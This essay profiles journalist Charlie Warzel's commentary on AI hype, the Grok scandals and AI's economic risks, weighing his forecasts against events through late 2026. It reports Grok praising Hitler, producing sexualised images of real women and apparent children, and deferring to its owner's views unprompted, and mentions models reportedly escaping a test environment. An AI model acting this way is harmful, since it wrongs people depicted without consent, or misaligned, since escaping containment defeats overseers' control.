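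The wider idea did much better than Thrive. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions and records, and said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. Google made its own Health Coach available worldwide, starting with a conversation about the user's goals, routine and injuries. (Thrive's chief executive, DeCarlos Love, had previously worked on Google's watches and fitness trackers.) Altman had correctly judged that people were very willing to discuss their bodies with a chatbot, while Warzel had misjudged this.

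### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI built the chatbot Grok into X, the social network he owns. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and cast doubt on people with Jewish surnames, as The Irish Times noted. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a code change, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. The instructions xAI withdrew had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct.

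Musk had spent the previous weeks complaining that Grok repeated the views of mainstream media, and had promised to fix it. Warzel returned to the subject that November in an article with his Atlantic colleague Matteo Wong about owners who tune chatbots to their liking. The concern follows from his years covering social media. A platform's owner can promote or demote posts that users can see other people wrote, while a chatbot's owner can change the answer itself, and the user has no other version to compare it with.

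There is good evidence that Musk's company could do this and sometimes did. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without permission. In the same month as the article, Grok was telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on manipulative prompts.

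But a chatbot can also favour its owner without being told to. In July 2025 Willison found that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians. He could find no instruction to do so, and thought the model had probably inferred from Musk's ownership that his opinion was relevant. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the instructions. This makes it harder to infer an owner's intentions from a strange answer, as Warzel tends to do, though it doesn't reduce the owner's influence.

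The images that Grok produced around the new year of 2026 did more direct harm. Users replied to photographs of women on X and told Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour over 24 hours in early January. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear and did not separate altered photographs from images of invented people, so it overstates the number of real victims by an unknown amount.

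Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission later that month. Musk said his critics wanted an excuse for censorship. X first let only paying subscribers use Grok to make images in replies, which the British government called insulting to victims. X then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

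Musk's free-speech defence fits this case badly. It is strongest when a government threatens to block a whole network over what some of its users post. Here, the women in the photographs had not consented, and sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. X's own software produced the images and its own account published them, so X was doing more than hosting what users had made. Other companies had built in stricter limits, and X managed to do the same within two weeks.

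Warzel called the affair part of a "crisis of impunity". He means that powerful people now do openly what they would once have hidden or resigned over, because they have learned they won't be punished. Each time someone gets away with it, the next person has less reason to hold back. On this view, the pictures were bad, but it was worse that Musk could treat the outcry as a joke and an attack on his rights while the companies that did business with him kept quiet.

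Events that January partly supported Warzel. xAI announced $20 billion of new investment in the first week of the scandal. Apple and Google kept X and Grok in their app stores even though three American senators asked them to remove both. On the day that Ofcom opened its investigation, the US defence secretary said that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. But regulators on three continents acted within weeks and X gave way, at least on paper, which it would not have needed to do if Musk were beyond anyone's reach. He had much more impunity in Washington and among investors than in London, Brussels or Jakarta.

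## Essays and conversations: his argument about AI hype

Most of Warzel's essays about AI are about hype and how years of it affect people who neither build AI nor invest in it. Unlike his coverage of the Grok case, they don't blame one company for a specific act.

### Wonder and alarm in 2023

Warzel was at first more curious than suspicious about AI. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, he wrote "Is This the Week AI Changed Everything?", and he followed the release of GPT-4 the next month with "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?" On 21 March he discussed GPT-4 on the podcast *Plain English*. The conversation covered what the model could do, how it might change work and "why some people think it will bring about the apocalypse", according to Thompson's *The AI Revolution Could Be Bigger and Weirder Than We Can Imagine* (2023). Warzel has since largely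 continued to treat the apocalypse as something other people believe in.

### "AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event"

By 18 August 2025, when Warzel published *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, most of the wonder about AI had gone. The essay opens with Jim Acosta, a former CNN anchor, interviewing a chatbot version of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents had backed the project to campaign for gun control. The chatbot imitated his voice and drew on his writing and home videos, but its answers sounded like a press release. Oliver's father expected it to gain followers.

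Warzel was disgusted with Acosta and angry with the companies that sell such tools, but he couldn't bring himself to judge the parents. Oliver's mother talked to the chatbot for hours and loved hearing it say "I love you, Mommy". He called his mixture of shock, confusion and ambivalence "the defining emotion of the generative-AI era".

One strange interview couldn't support such a large claim, so Warzel added other evidence. Some people had suffered delusional breakdowns after growing attached to chatbots. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In a Quinnipiac poll, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, though many workers thought their own jobs were safe. The poll measures worry, not the feeling of losing one's mind. Warzel's evidence for that feeling was mostly his own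 reaction and conversations he had overheard, including a produce seller's half-hearted joke that AI can't grow blueberries.

He then turned to how executives talk. Altman had told the comedian Theo Von that data centres might eventually cover much of the world, unless people put them in space, perhaps in a Dyson sphere (a vast structure around the sun that would capture its energy). Warzel wondered what somebody listening on the way to the grocery store was supposed to do with this. "This isn't a business plan; it's an idle daydream," he wrote, though investors were spending money on such daydreams.

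Warzel complains that the AI industry has supplied the language for the whole discussion. If today's AI is always described as "just the beginning", people argue about a future machine on its builders' terms and neglect the products they already have. A year earlier, he had described faith as something AI companies ask of their customers. He now described its effect on everyone else, including people who had never shared it.

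In the last part of the essay, Warzel considers a possibility between a godlike machine and a fraud, in which generative AI turns out to be "good enough", useful to many people without being revolutionary. Schools might still stop working as students took their answers from chatbots. The internet would fill with junk, the economy would depend on enormous debts, and people would hand over much of their thinking for a technology that never came close to the grandest promises made about it. He calls this "the real doomer scenario" and finds it the most frightening because it is the only one that doesn't sound insane.

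This is a good argument against waiting for AGI before dealing with the harm existing products do. But the tragedy it describes depends on the promises failing. If AI does cure cancers, the same disruption may still be unfair or reckless, but it will not have resulted from a delusion.

### How the forecasts fared

Much of the essay consists of questions, but Warzel stated outright that models "don't think", and that there was "little compelling evidence" they would evolve without "some kind of quantum research leap". GPT-5 had just come out to mixed reviews, with simple arithmetic errors and hallucinations, and he thought Altman might be hedging against slower progress in a recent blog post.

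Fifteen months later that forecast had failed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Warzel had asked what would follow if models never developed the creative ingenuity behind human intelligence. It is hard to define such ingenuity in a way that excludes this proof.

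A mathematician's triumph might be weak evidence of ordinary usefulness, which was the subject of the "good enough" scenario. The Remote Labor Index is a better test because it gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), published two months after the essay, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3%. The model still fell short on more than half of the projects, but such a large improvement in thirteen months shows that the technology had not levelled off.

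Warzel's phrase about a research leap doesn't save his argument, because the agents that impressed him six months later were still built on large language models. He has so far been right that hallucinations would persist. Many others also underestimated AI. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The executives Warzel mocked for their breathlessness therefore had a better idea of what was coming than most of the people who doubted them.

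His worry about the financial risks of AI has held up better. In the essay he called AI spending a "ticking time bomb" in the world's financial system, and at the end of October he and Matteo Wong described how an AI crash could happen. By one calculation, AI spending accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Technology companies' share of the S&P 500's value had risen from 22% to about a third since the launch of ChatGPT. With so much of the economy dependent on AI, a crash could hurt people who had never bought an AI share.

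OpenAI's results for 2026 support both sides. The Next Web reported in November 2026 (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) that third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year, but that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, spending about two dollars for each one it took in. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that annualised revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Customers plainly want the product, but it is still unknown whether they will ever pay enough for it, and no crash had come by early December 2026. Warzel, who complained in 2024 that AI companies never say when a promise counts as broken, gave no date for the crash himself.

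### Complaints that survive better models

Much of the essay's argument holds even if AI models are capable. A more lifelike copy of Joaquin Oliver would raise harder questions about who may speak for the dead. If AI companies are building something that can do a large share of paid work, it matters more that their executives set the terms of the discussion. Warzel also worried that chatbots were giving people "one canonical answer" in place of an internet where they compared sources. As that answer becomes more reliable, people are more likely to accept it without checking.

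In August 2024, after Donald Trump posted an AI-generated picture of Kamala Harris addressing a communist rally, Warzel also wrote "The MAGA Aesthetic Is AI Slop". Such a picture shows supporters the world as they already imagine it, so it works as propaganda even if nobody mistakes it for a photograph, and tools that detect fakes don't help against it.

In May 2026 the journalist Peter Kafka pressed him on whether it matters if a machine made something. Warzel's answer depended on how little effort had gone into it and what it displaced, according to the transcript published as StationLM's *The Internet’s Let-It-Rip Era, With The Atlantic's Charlie Warzel* (2026). He said "who cares" if a chief executive runs a LinkedIn post through ChatGPT. But a website that churns out a list of the ten best smoke detectors, he argued, buries the work of people who tested some, and a buyer needs one that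 won't malfunction. He feared that political operators would use the same method to mass-produce propaganda.

Kafka objected that all this sounded like a faster version of what the internet already had. Macedonian websites had published fake news during the 2016 election, and junk had clogged Google's product searches for years. He was right that slop is not new, but the Macedonians had to pay or persuade people to write, which limited how much they could publish. AI removes most of that expense and effort, and better models make the junk harder to recognise.

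### What changed in 2026

Warzel revised his view of the technology quickly. On 20 February 2026 he opened an episode of *Galaxy Brain* by saying the winter had brought the first "paradigm shift" since chatbots, according to the transcript in StationLM's *The AI-Panic Cycle* (2026). He meant coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which carry out a series of tasks on a user's computer instead of answering one question at a time. He had used Claude Code to update his blog, and he liked telling a computer to do a computer's job instead of asking a language model to act like a therapist.

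Warzel also criticized the people selling AI. Ten days earlier, Matt Shumer, an AI executive, had published a post comparing the moment to February 2020, just before Covid shut down much of the world. It drew 83 million views in six days. Warzel thought Shumer was partly promoting his own interests, and that describing AI as important enough to be dangerous was "just good marketing". He granted that the post drew on real fears about jobs and the speed of change. But he found it nonsensical that people who had set out to transform the world would panic when their product improved, and asked whether they were "afraid of their own shadow".

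His guest, the technologist Anil Dash, later wrote in *Talking through the tech reckoning* (2026) that the conversation started from "alarmist hype" within the industry. Dash blamed isolation and competition for attention, along with some honest enthusiasm. His main concern was labour. He argued that companies sell these tools to employers as a way to control workers. He also argued that programmers welcome AI because it takes over their drudgery, while writers and artists find that it takes over the creative work and leaves them the drudgery. Dash wanted open models trained only on data people had agreed to share. Warzel liked the idea but admitted that he became pessimistic whenever he considered the money behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He had more hope of a public backlash, because people who lose work to AI will notice it in a way that people who joined Facebook did not.

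A week later, another guest gave a better answer to his question about shadows. In StationLM's *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun described the "doomers", who expect a superhuman AI to kill everyone, and the accelerationists, who want to build as fast as possible. Many early researchers were doomers who entered the field to prevent the disaster. They have since split over whether it is moral to work at an AI company. Someone with that history has good reason to be frightened when the technology advances, so the fear can be explained without a marketing motive.

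Sun herself thought the doomers had been wrong to imagine a single threshold after which an AI would improve itself and take over. She saw progress as gradual and uneven, with AI discovering new proteins before it could count the letters in "strawberry". "ChatGPT is not escaping its cage," she said. Warzel agreed that predictions tend to be "way too sexy and way too logical", and thought that arguing about when AGI would arrive meant accepting the companies' story.

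Later events weakened that reassurance. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They did so after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment (Fortune, 2026). Escaping a test is much less serious than a takeover, but Sun had used the absence of one as evidence of safety.

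In May Warzel told the television host Chris Hayes that "we all have AI psychosis". He included bosses who accept only summaries made with Microsoft's Copilot, programmers high on their own productivity, and sceptics who ignore AI and wait for it to go away. The previous August he had described a mass delusion about AI, and he now applied the idea to some of AI's critics as well.

Warzel's main fear had also changed, from AI never delivering, which had worried him in 2025, to AI succeeding, as he told Hayes in StationLM's *Chris Hayes on Calibrating Your AI Anxiety* (2026). Investors had put in so much money, he argued, that only an extraordinary return could satisfy them. AI would have to work very well to produce that return, and it would then probably put many people out of work faster than governments could respond. Hayes saw two possible outcomes: a huge dislocation if the investment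 paid off and a damaging bust if it didn't. He added that a technology can be both useful and overfunded, as American railways were before the depression of 1893.

Warzel and Hayes disagreed about what AI will remain unable to do. Warzel took comfort in the fact that no training gives a model the experience of "being a sack of meat walking through the world". Hayes wasn't sure this limit was permanent, since engineers could build robots with senses. He also noticed that each time AI did something sceptics had said it couldn't, they named something else. Events since August 2025 have supported Hayes more than Warzel.

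That summer Warzel interviewed the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow about *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. A reverse centaur is Doctorow's term for a worker who serves a machine instead of being helped by it. In *How to Think About AI Before It's Too Late*, Warzel presented the conversation as a case against "this particular ideology behind AI", not against the technology, and said some critics seemed unable to engage with its usefulness. Doctorow goes further. Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, summarise his position as the view that the investment bubble and the new working arrangements matter more than anything the technology can or can't do. Warzel can't quite make that argument, because his fear about jobs depends on what the technology can do.

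### Existential risk and his critics

Warzel doesn't argue that AI could never cause human extinction, but he says it isn't what keeps him up at night. Talking to Hayes, he borrowed the doomers' best-known example, the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that destroys humanity because its only goal is to make more paper clips. For Warzel, the equivalent disaster was a society that had nothing left to do and had given up writing, which is how people learn to think.

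This choice of emphasis is defensible for a reporter who knows labour and media better than machine learning, but his explanation of other people's fear is weaker. Marketing may explain a viral post by an executive, but it does much less to explain why employees resign or ask the government to slow their own industry down. Fortune counted the July letter or the resignations that followed it as at least the fifth such episode since 2023. Warzel and Hao had themselves found OpenAI employees in 2023 who were privately afraid of what they were building.

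Doctorow has drawn a similar objection from a reader who admires him. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* objects to his cynicism about the AI safety movement and rebuts the claim that AI risk is an invention. Its title also suggests that concerns about extinction and working conditions need not be rival causes, a point Warzel tends to miss. Sun told Warzel in February that safety researchers who once rolled their eyes at job losses were finding common ground with people who wanted to slow AI down for economic reasons.

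Other critics think commentators underrate the technology itself. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk argues that history will divide into the time before AI and the time after it, and that too many people still refuse to see this. The charge fits Warzel's views in August 2025 fairly well, but his views in 2026 much less. The computer scientist Cal Newport has stayed closer to Warzel's earlier position. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligent AI but can still do damage by trying.

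The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are on the opposite side, and are proud to be called "AI hype busters," according to KQED. They wrote *The AI Con* and host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Four days after Warzel's essay came out, the podcast's *“AI” skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025) presented the essay's headline as a sign that opinion was shifting. Warzel was less of an ally than this suggested, since he had called chatbots "truly helpful coding tools" in the same essay.

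They share his focus on labour but are much more hostile to talk of extinction. In a 2026 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a speaker praised a politician's long record on workers' rights but regretted the "doomer shibboleths" in his opening statements. They fear that anyone who calls AI powerful, even as a warning, is advertising it. Warzel shares their suspicion of executives, but since February 2026 he has been willing to say that the tools work. This puts him in a better position to write about the people whose jobs the tools threaten, since telling them the threat is only hype doesn't help them.
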